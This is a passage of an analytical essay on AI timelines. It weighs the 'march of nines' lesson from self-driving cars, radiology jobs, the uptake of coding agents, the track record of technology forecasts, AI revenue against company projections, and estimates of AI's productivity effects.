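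Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made this argument in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He recalled a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and he thought then that the product was very close. He describes what followed as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and reaching 99% adds the second and 99.9% the third. He says each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and he thinks his team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla.

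### How many nines does the work need?

Even if Karpathy's rule is right, it implies long delays only for work that needs many nines. If each nine, or tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes T years, then going from a failure rate of f₀ to f₁ takes T × log₁₀(f₀/f₁) years. Based on Karpathy's recollection, T was between 1.7 and 2.5 years at Tesla. At that pace, a product that has to go from one failure in ten to one in a million needs five more nines, which would take 8 to 12 years, while one that only has to reach one in a hundred needs one more nine, or about two years.

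Language models may also be gaining nines faster than Tesla did. If failures come at a constant rate, each doubling of the time horizon halves that rate, so a nine, which is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes about 3.3 doublings. That is roughly a year at the doubling time of 3.6 months that The Information reported. A constant failure rate is a crude assumption, and a nine probably takes longer than a year on work messier than METR's tasks.

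The rule is one engineer's impression. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had gained, and he didn't say whether he was counting trips, miles or something else.

### What held up cars, and what would hold up office work

Karpathy thinks the gap between demo and product is widest where failure has severe consequences, and driving is an obvious case. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts that investigators found the software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A bad first draft of a report usually takes only time to fix. Nobody can review a car's left turn before the car makes it, but someone can read a draft before anyone relies on it.

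Partial success is also more useful in office work than in driving. If a car needs a human to take over without warning for 1% of a trip, a driver has to sit in it the whole way, so it saves no labour. An assistant that writes three usable letters out of four does save labour if the letters are quick to check. This may be the most important difference, because firms can pay for and use AI for years before it is reliable enough to work alone.

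Cars also cost a lot to build. Investors had put at least $160 billion into autonomous vehicles by late 2022, according to an estimate that Rinehart cites, and the fleets were still small. Patel pointed out that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but added that large-scale knowledge work would still take an enormous amount of computing hardware.

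Robotaxi companies need permission from each state or city, while an accounting firm can usually start using a chatbot without asking a regulator. Karpathy still expects law, insurance and public opinion to slow other AI somewhat. People have stopped Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he wonders what the equivalent will be for other AI. Rinehart, who has long been pessimistic about self-driving cars, thinks the legal worries were overblown even for self-driving cars, because product liability law has adapted well to new technology.

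Patel also objected that much of the decade went into getting cars to perceive their surroundings and show some common sense, and language models already have a good deal of both. Moving them into a new occupation might therefore be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models' existing abilities would save that much work. The Remote Labor Index gives some support to Karpathy, because models were weak at video and 3D design, and some to Patel, because their overall success rate rose quickly.

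### Work that does resemble driving

Some other kinds of work have the features that delayed self-driving cars. In medicine, a missed tumour can kill, and regulators and insurers decide who may make a diagnosis. Operators of power grids and water systems can't try out a control system by letting it fail. Karpathy also includes production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

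Patel noted that people make a driving mistake about every seven years on average, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be hard to release. He and Karpathy agreed that the standard is even harder for an agent than it sounds, because AI writes code constantly and would get through seven years' worth of human output in much less than seven years. A fleet of agents encounters rare situations often, as a fleet of cars does.

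The same office task can move into this group when people supervise it less. An AI system that drafts payments for a clerk to approve can be wrong fairly often, but one that sends the payments itself needs several more nines of reliability. Office work tolerates errors largely because people check it, and full automation would have to remove the labour of checking too. The self-driving case is therefore a poor guide to how soon people will use AI at work, but a better guide to how soon firms will let it work unsupervised. Transformative AI probably requires a good deal of unsupervised work.

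### Radiology

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. In May 2026, 7,469 radiologist job postings were open, about a fifth of them for more than 60 days.

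Radiologists' pay has also risen, to an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The economist Joshua Gans quotes a slightly older figure of $520,000, over 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that time, so the real increase was about a tenth. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The projected 5% is about half radiology's growth over the past decade.

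In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only the analysis of images, and on that narrower claim he may have been partly right. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even if AI reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist on average, it will still make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. Someone then has to check each decision, so better average accuracy doesn't necessarily save much labour.

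Radiology has been a pioneer among medical fields in using AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, so slow adoption by doctors is not a good explanation. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two of these tasks, doctors spend more time on the others. Demand also grew, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population was ageing and more people had insurance, and partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

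Payment rules would have protected radiologists' jobs in any case. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so hospitals would need radiologists even if AI never made a mistake. We can therefore learn very little from the employment figures about how well AI reads scans. We can learn from them that a forecast of what AI can do, even a correct one, isn't enough to predict what will happen to the people who do the work.

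### Software went the other way

Programmers took up AI much faster. In October 2025, Karpathy marvelled to Patel that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had not existed a year earlier. The developer Simon Willison (2026) dates an "inflection point" to that November, when in his view the agents became really good. His example is Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, whose recorded code contributions were sparse for most of 2025, then rose sharply from December. One enthusiastic executive is weak evidence, but METR's second trial also lost developers who didn't want to work without AI.

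AI programming tools faced few of the obstacles that self-driving cars did. They need no permit and run on computers that programmers already have. Automatic tests catch many mistakes, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

People overstate the contrast with driving, however, because they compare different milestones. They count a coding agent as a success when programmers use it, but a self-driving car only when it has no driver. Tesla was already selling Autopilot, a driving aid that a person supervises, in the mid-2010s. If we count only important code that goes into use without anyone checking it, software has made much less progress. Fast adoption of coding agents is good evidence against a ten-year wait for useful AI, but weaker evidence against a long wait for AI that needs no supervision.

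### Do technology forecasts usually err in one direction?

When people argue that AI will be late, they think of self-driving cars because those were late, so we can't use the example to estimate how often technologies are late. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), for instance, lists failed predictions about self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, though it also discusses experts who wrongly declared new technologies impossible.

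One could just as easily choose an example where progress came sooner than predicted. Experts forecast that the price of batteries for electric trucks would fall to around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the market reached that price in 2024.

A few researchers have collected forecasts more systematically. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, written for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts that governments, institutes and other organisations had made at least ten years ahead. The predicted dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) had found the same for technology alone, but Mullins was one of those colleagues, so the two results aren't fully independent.

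Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts whose event had happened. If someone predicted a technology for 1990 and it still doesn't exist, the forecast was far too optimistic, but it isn't counted in the average. This matters most for the experts. Only 19 of their 58 forecasts came true, and those came true about six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look pessimistic. Nearly all of the 58 came from one 1964 RAND study, and some of that study's predictions described things that seem to have existed already, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers.

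Other studies are designed in a way that can reveal only overoptimistic forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel graded the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. On such a list, an innovation counts as a miss if it fails to appear by the deadline, but not if it appears sooner than expected. People who think a technology is impossible also rarely publish a date for it, so collections of dated forecasts probably contain too many optimists.

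Whether a prediction came true also depends on what counts as arrival. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had army scientists grade 81 predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020, and overall accuracy was high. But a technology counted as having arrived if one working system had qualified in tests anywhere in the world, or if someone was using it experimentally. Waymo claims to have given a fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015, so "self-driving cars by 2020" would probably have counted as correct.

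Forecasts about computing have done relatively well. Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions on computers and communication were correct, compared with under half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found computer and robotics forecasts more accurate than the rest, but couldn't explain why. These results are mildly reassuring about AI forecasts, but they don't show whether to move those forecasts earlier or later.

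Forecasts of technology costs and forecasts about new products tend to err in opposite directions. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both experts and models had been too pessimistic about the costs of five out of six energy technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Forecasts about new products tend to be too optimistic. The magazine Technology Review picked a set of breakthrough technologies between 2001 and 2005. By the time of *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, only four of them had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had passed that mark.

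So forecasters seem to underestimate steady improvement in products that factories already make in large numbers, and to overestimate how soon a new product will find a large market. The experts in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, which fits this pattern if we count it as a new product, since companies were making very little of it. This is a loose pattern from a handful of studies, and extrapolating steady improvement can also go badly wrong. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends, and found 7% of them accurate.

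Benchmark scores are more like battery prices, because many developers are improving an existing technology and measuring it constantly. AI that does whole jobs without supervision is closer to a new product, like robotaxis. If the pattern holds, forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores could still expect AI to do whole jobs sooner than it will. The economic growth that defines transformative AI may be even harder to predict. In Mullins's data, only 18% of forecasts about the economy came true close to the predicted date, compared with 37% of those about technology.

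## Were adoption and revenue underpredicted as well?

AI sales could follow the pattern of battery prices or that of new products. Which pattern they follow matters for the fourth step of the argument, that employers and customers deploy what AI can do. Since late 2022, AI companies and their executives have made enough dated predictions to compare with what happened. They mostly predicted too little revenue, but their predictions about users, agents and code were mostly too high.

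| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | | | |
| OpenAI | December 2022 | $1 billion in 2024† | About $3.7 billion† |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | $11.6 billion in 2025† | About $13 billion† |
| Dario Amodei | December 2025 | Anthropic's revenue probably passes OpenAI's within a year | Run rates of $71 billion and about $50 billion† in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Plan for 2026 | Growth of at most 10x a year | 80x annualised in the first quarter, 9x over ten months |
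| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | $10.9 billion in the second quarter† | $11.6 billion (filed) |
| **People** | | | |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | A billion ChatGPT users within a year | 800 million a week in October 2025 |
| **Firms** | | | |
| US firms, about themselves | February 2024 | 6.6% using AI by autumn 2024 | About 6% |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Partly true, mainly in programming |
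| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |

† These figures come from leaked documents or unnamed people. "Filed" means that the figure is in Anthropic's stock-market filing.

Companies raising money have a reason to project high revenue, so it is more surprising when their projections turn out too low. The AI Digest survey's respondents, who had no such reason, also forecast too little revenue for 2025. Even *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

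### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

The best-known underprediction is Anthropic's forecast of its own growth. In a May 2026 talk, Amodei said that the company had prepared for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth in a year, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80x in the first quarter. His wording in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* makes clear that tenfold was the top of the range. VentureBeat quotes another line from the same talk, about planning "for a world of 10x growth per year", which sounds more like a central forecast.

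Growth of 80x a year means about tripling every quarter, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81. Anthropic's run rate grew at about that pace, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*) to about $30 billion by the time of the talk.

Anthropic's recorded revenue grew more slowly. The company published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $2,545 million for the first nine months of 2025. That leaves $2.0 billion for the last quarter. A similar subtraction gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which is 2.3 times as much. At that rate, revenue would grow 29-fold in a year. The first-quarter total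 includes January, when sales were much lower than in March.

US securities rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the quarterly ones. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Still, a company is legally liable for what it files, so these figures are much more reliable than the leaks and interviews that forecasters relied on before.

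Growth then slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The run rate was $47 billion in late May, $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September, and reached $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. If we annualise growth over each interval as Amodei did, it was 7x from May to July, 1.7x in August and September, and nearly 5x in October. Anthropic's annualised growth rate within a single year could therefore be anything from 1.7x to 80x, depending on the period chosen.

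The plan will look much better over the whole year than the talk suggested. The run rate rose ninefold from the end of 2025 to the end of October, and another $9 billion in the last two months would make the increase tenfold. Recorded revenue will almost certainly grow more than tenfold. Ten times the 2025 figure is $45.9 billion, and Anthropic had recorded $33.2 billion by September. If it records another $20 billion in the last quarter, as the October run rate implies, revenue for the year will be between 11 and 12 times that of 2025.

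This would be the third such year in a row, after revenue grew 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025. Someone who extended the trend would have forecast 2026 fairly well. Anthropic treated a continuation of the trend as its best case, presumably because, like Erdil, it expected such fast growth to slow. But this was a plan for buying computing capacity, and it was sensible to plan for less than the company hoped to sell, because a company that buys enough for 80x growth and then grows 10x could go bankrupt.

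Anthropic's plan also affected its revenue. Amodei blamed the company's shortage of computing power on unexpected demand, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company turned to Elon Musk, a rival, for more. Customers may have wanted to buy more than Anthropic could supply, in which case the company underestimated demand by more than its revenue shows.

Anthropic's short-range projections were closer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relays press reports, gives a company projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The filed result was 6% higher. Anthropic made this projection partway through the quarter, so it was a much easier forecast.

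### Which revenue figure counts

OpenAI's early projections were further off. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Its actual revenue that year was nearly four times as much. By September 2024, OpenAI had two years of sales to extrapolate from, and its projection for 2025 was only about 12% too low, according to company documents seen by The New York Times. All of these figures came from leaks. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders can't yet check them against its accounts.

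The revenue figure used to judge a forecast can be disputed. In late September 2026, several news organisations put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times put it near $50 billion, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers. A forecast of $60 billion would have looked too low in September and too high in October.

Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* attributes the error to bad arithmetic by investors. They had a figure of $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and increased the figure by that percentage to get $68 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that an unnamed person gave CNBC a different explanation, that the $68 billion was OpenAI's gross revenue from certain partnerships and other sales, calculated that way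 so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

When cloud providers resell an AI model, the developer's reported revenue depends on whether it reports gross or net. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use the model and the provider keeps $20, the developer records $100 in gross revenue or $80 in net revenue. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net.

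This affects Amodei's forecast in the table. In December 2025, he told Fortune (2026) that perhaps the most likely outcome was that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By September, Anthropic was clearly ahead on the published run rates, at $71 billion to OpenAI's roughly $50 billion. If the unnamed person is right and OpenAI's comparable figure is $68 billion, Anthropic's lead was only 4%, which is too small to establish which company was ahead. Either way, the forecast was good, since Anthropic's run rate was still $9 billion at the end of 2025.

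### People and firms

Most of Anthropic's recent revenue growth seems to come from existing customers buying more AI, rather than from new customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the latest twelve months was about 13 times that of the previous twelve. If the retention figure covers all of Anthropic's customers, roughly two thirds of the latest year's revenue came from customers it already had.

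The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year also grew, from about 950 to about 11,900 in one year. But the United States alone has around six million firms with employees, so spending at this level is still rare.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In February 2024, 5.4% said they did, and their plans implied that 6.6% would by early autumn. About 6% did that autumn, so firms slightly overpredicted their own adoption. However, a forecast only half a year ahead isn't a demanding test, and use rose faster in 2025.

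In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any part of the business. The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to more than 17%. A forecast of 13% for the end of 2025 would have been too high under the old question and too low under the new one. Neither version measures how much a firm uses AI, so a firm where one employee drafts emails with it counts the same as one where agents write most of the software.

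Household surveys show much wider use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 44.6% of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2024 and 54.6% did a year later. In their comparison with earlier technologies, about 20% of people used personal computers and about 30% used the internet three years after the first mass-market product. A forecaster relying on those precedents would have greatly underpredicted AI use. But the comparison exaggerates how much more people wanted AI, because they could try ChatGPT free on devices they already owned, whereas a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s.

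OpenAI's own target for users was too high. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that the company was aiming for a billion users over the following year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and about 900 million in February 2026, two months after the deadline. The miss was small compared with most of the benchmark misses, and targets are supposed to be ambitious. Still, the user target was too high in the same year that forecasts of OpenAI's revenue were too low.

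### Agents and code

In January 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes this prediction hard to score. Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents that year, but the claim about companies' output was less accurate. At the end of 2025, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30 billion, or roughly a thousandth of US output, and much of it came from chatbot subscriptions.

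Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. The forecast was clearly wrong for the world's programmers as a whole, since many of them had barely used agents half a year later. At Anthropic, which builds the tools and has strong reasons to use them, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing. That is a year after the first deadline, though the share may have passed 90% some months earlier. So on the most generous reading, the forecast came true up to a year late.

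The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. A programmer may spend the morning deciding what to build and the afternoon checking the result, without typing any of the code. Anthropic still employed about 5,300 people in September, and its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year.

Revenue and the use of agents depend on much the same technology, but forecasts of the two turned out differently. One likely reason is that firms pay for AI long before it can work alone, whereas Altman and Amodei were predicting something closer to the ability to do a whole job. Their forecasts were too early, like those for self-driving cars, but by months instead of many years.

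### Does revenue follow capability?

The AI Futures Project has observed that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. At that rate, each additional point corresponds to about 17% more revenue. A model that scores 5 points above a forecast would correspond to slightly more than twice the revenue implied by the forecast score.

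If this relation holds, it connects steps 2 and 4 of the argument even if we don't know how well benchmarks measure job-level competence. The amount customers pay would show that higher scores mean more useful AI.

But the relation covers only a few years, and both numbers rose almost continuously during that time. Any two things that grow steadily will fit a curve like this, whether or not one causes the other. Over the same period, AI companies also built far more computing capacity, hired sales staff and released new products such as coding agents. To separate the effect of capability from the effects of these other factors, we would need periods when they moved differently.

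Anthropic's 2026 results are a rough test of whether revenue closely follows capability. By the formula, 80x annualised growth corresponds to about 28 index points a year, and the third quarter's growth, which annualises to 4.6x, corresponds to 10. If revenue followed capability closely, Anthropic's models should have been improving much more slowly by autumn. But METR concluded from its study at the company that they were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Revenue could still follow capability over several years, since customers may take months to respond to a better model and a shortage of computing power may have held sales back. But we can infer little about a quarter's revenue from good benchmark results in the same quarter.

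Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives another reason for doubt. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion from the combined $30 billion at the end of 2025 leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI and xAI. By September, OpenAI alone was near $50 billion, so its revenue had grown by a factor of about 2.4 or slightly more, while Anthropic's had grown by a factor of 7.9. For the formula to hold for each company, Anthropic's models would have had to improve more than twice as fast as OpenAI's. But the two companies' best models were together at the top when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. Much of the difference in growth must come from what the companies sell, whom they sell it to, and how they count revenue.

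The relation also can't continue for long unless AI makes the world economy far larger than it is today. The two companies' combined run rate was about $121 billion in September. If the relation held, a gain of 15 points from there would raise it to $1.2 trillion, 30 points to $12 trillion, and 45 points to $121 trillion, which is more than the whole world produced last year. People who expect transformative AI soon think that much growth is possible, but they can't use the relation as independent evidence for it.

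### How large the revenue is

World output last year was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so revenue of $100 billion is about 0.085% of it. The leading companies' combined run rate rose by about $91 billion between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Even if all of that had been new output, it would have added less than 0.1% to the world economy.

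This comparison is crude because output counts only the value of final goods and services. When a law firm pays for Claude, the payment is a cost of producing legal services, and it raises total output only if the firm produces more or better services as a result. Revenue can overstate the economic effect if firms pay for experiments they later abandon. It can also understate the effect, since a programmer who saves $1,000 worth of time with a $100 subscription adds only $100 to the AI company's sales.

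Falling prices make revenue grow more slowly than use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. So a forecaster who correctly predicted how much people would use AI could still have overpredicted revenue.

Some of the revenue comes from the AI industry itself. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which would be roughly $2 billion on revenue of $33 billion. Mint's article suggests that these customers probably include other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. These sales are real, but they don't show that the rest of the economy is adopting AI.

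A small share can grow quickly. The combined run rate quadrupled in nine months, a pace of about 6.4x a year. At that pace, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about two and a half years. If it only doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years. Anthropic's third quarter gives some reason to expect the slower pace, but growth of 14% in October gives some reason to doubt that the slowdown will continue.

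Anthropic could cover its fixed spending commitments with much slower revenue growth than it has had. It has promised to spend about $901 billion, mostly on computing, and $452 billion of that is due by the end of 2030. The payments due in the year to September 2027 total $71 billion, which is less than its October revenue run rate, and the rest of the $452 billion averages about $117 billion a year. These figures exclude the company's other costs and some further commitments without a fixed price.

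Investors disagree widely about what comes next. They bought Anthropic's shares in November at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The research firm New Constructs had put its worth at $150 billion. In its filing, Anthropic cites the research firm IDC's estimate that AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and says this is probably too low. Spread over six years, that is about 3% of last year's world output per year. This would be a very large effect for one technology, but even twice that would fall well short of an industrial revolution.

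## Have the predicted effects on productivity and jobs appeared?

Revenue shows what customers pay for AI, but the fifth step of the argument is about what the whole economy produces. Economists track this with labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. TFP therefore doesn't rise merely because firms buy more machines.

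Haskel and Corrado quote forecasts that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over a decade. Most of these forecasters used the same basic method, which is to estimate how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, but they disagree about those numbers.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become slightly cheaper, the economy gains roughly their share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. Applied to $100 of GDP, they work like this:

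1. About 20% of GDP comes from tasks that are "exposed", meaning that AI could help with them. That is $20.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks, which leaves $4.60.
3. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, or $2.46.
4. AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 66 cents.

TFP therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu presents this as an upper limit.

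Some of the inputs come from work on rather different questions. The 23% comes from a study that estimated how many computer vision tasks US firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. The 27% is an average from trials of early chatbots with customer-service staff and people doing writing tasks.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The formula covers only the gains from making some of today's tasks cheaper. It has no term for new products or for faster scientific research, and many people who expect transformative AI soon base their forecasts on faster research. Acemoglu's result is therefore an estimate of AI's effect as a tool for existing work, and citing it as evidence that AI won't do more than that would be circular.

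Better-than-expected benchmark scores could mean that Acemoglu's estimates of the share of tasks AI can help with and the average savings on each task are too low. If both should be twice as large, the predicted productivity gain over ten years rises from 0.66% to 2.7%, which is about four times the original forecast but still small.

### Why other forecasts are higher

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain about ten times as large. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes if only that row's input changes.

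| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The exposed share matters most, and the evidence on it is the most divided. Two studies that went through jobs task by task put it at 18.5% and 19.9%. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assumed would be similar to the share of GDP. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts the exposed share of labour income at 40%. With 40% and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the gain is 4.6%.

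They have a stronger case that AI will be profitable to use on a larger share of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu's estimate of 23% assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the share would reach about half within a decade.

Anthropic skips this step in its own estimate, according to *AI Economics* (2026), on the grounds that people who already use its Claude models for a task must think it worthwhile. This is reasonable for tasks people already use Claude for, but it doesn't show that AI would be worth using for other tasks. Anthropic estimates 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the work.

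*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's exposed share but replaces his 27% saving with 175%, a projection of how much future models will raise workers' productivity. It also leaves out his 23% profitability step. Multiplying its three inputs gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive does the same task in 36% of the time, so the labour cost falls by 64%. Using 64% as the saving gives a gain of about 7%, and restoring the profitability step reduces it to 1.7%.

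The best-known high forecast is from Goldman Sachs economists. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. The economists used a government database of what people do in over 900 occupations, and assumed that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to a middling level of difficulty. On this basis, AI could automate a quarter of work tasks, only slightly more than the share Acemoglu counted as exposed to AI.

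The gap between Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu comes mostly from how much they assume AI will raise the productivity of people who keep their jobs, and exposure explains little of it. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace 7% of workers and help another 63%. They based the second group's gains on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where workers' productivity typically grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. If 63% of workers gained 2 points a year, that would add about 1.3 points a year overall. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI replaced nobody, their estimate fell only from 1.5 to 1.2 points a year. The forecast therefore depends on most of the workforce gaining as much each year for a decade as workers at the firms that adopted AI first, and those firms probably had unusually good uses for it.

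The estimate also depends on how capable AI becomes. It falls to 0.3 points if AI can only do easy tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and rises to 2.9 points if it can do hard ones, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital.

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues published three scenarios in 2026. According to the MIT Stone Center, total factor productivity rises by 2030 by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. The extreme gain amounts to 2.1 percentage points a year. Adding that to normal US growth of about 2% gives roughly 4%, which is below the 5% that some forecasters use as the threshold for transformative AI, though extra investment could push growth higher.

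### What the productivity statistics show

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, both revised upward.

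Figures for individual quarters are much less reliable than these averages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put annualised growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%, although productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year before. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reported growth of 2.8% for the next quarter, but by May the estimate had been cut to 1.8%. In 2026 the bureau raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

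Revisions can also change the longer averages. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025. It left output unchanged, so estimated output per hour rose, and average annual productivity growth since the end of 2019 went from 2.0% to 2.2%. This 0.2-point revision is about three times the annual effect that Acemoglu predicted from AI.

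The revision persuaded some economists. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the productivity gains found in individual studies weren't yet showing up in national statistics. In March 2026 he wrote that the new data showed signs of those gains.

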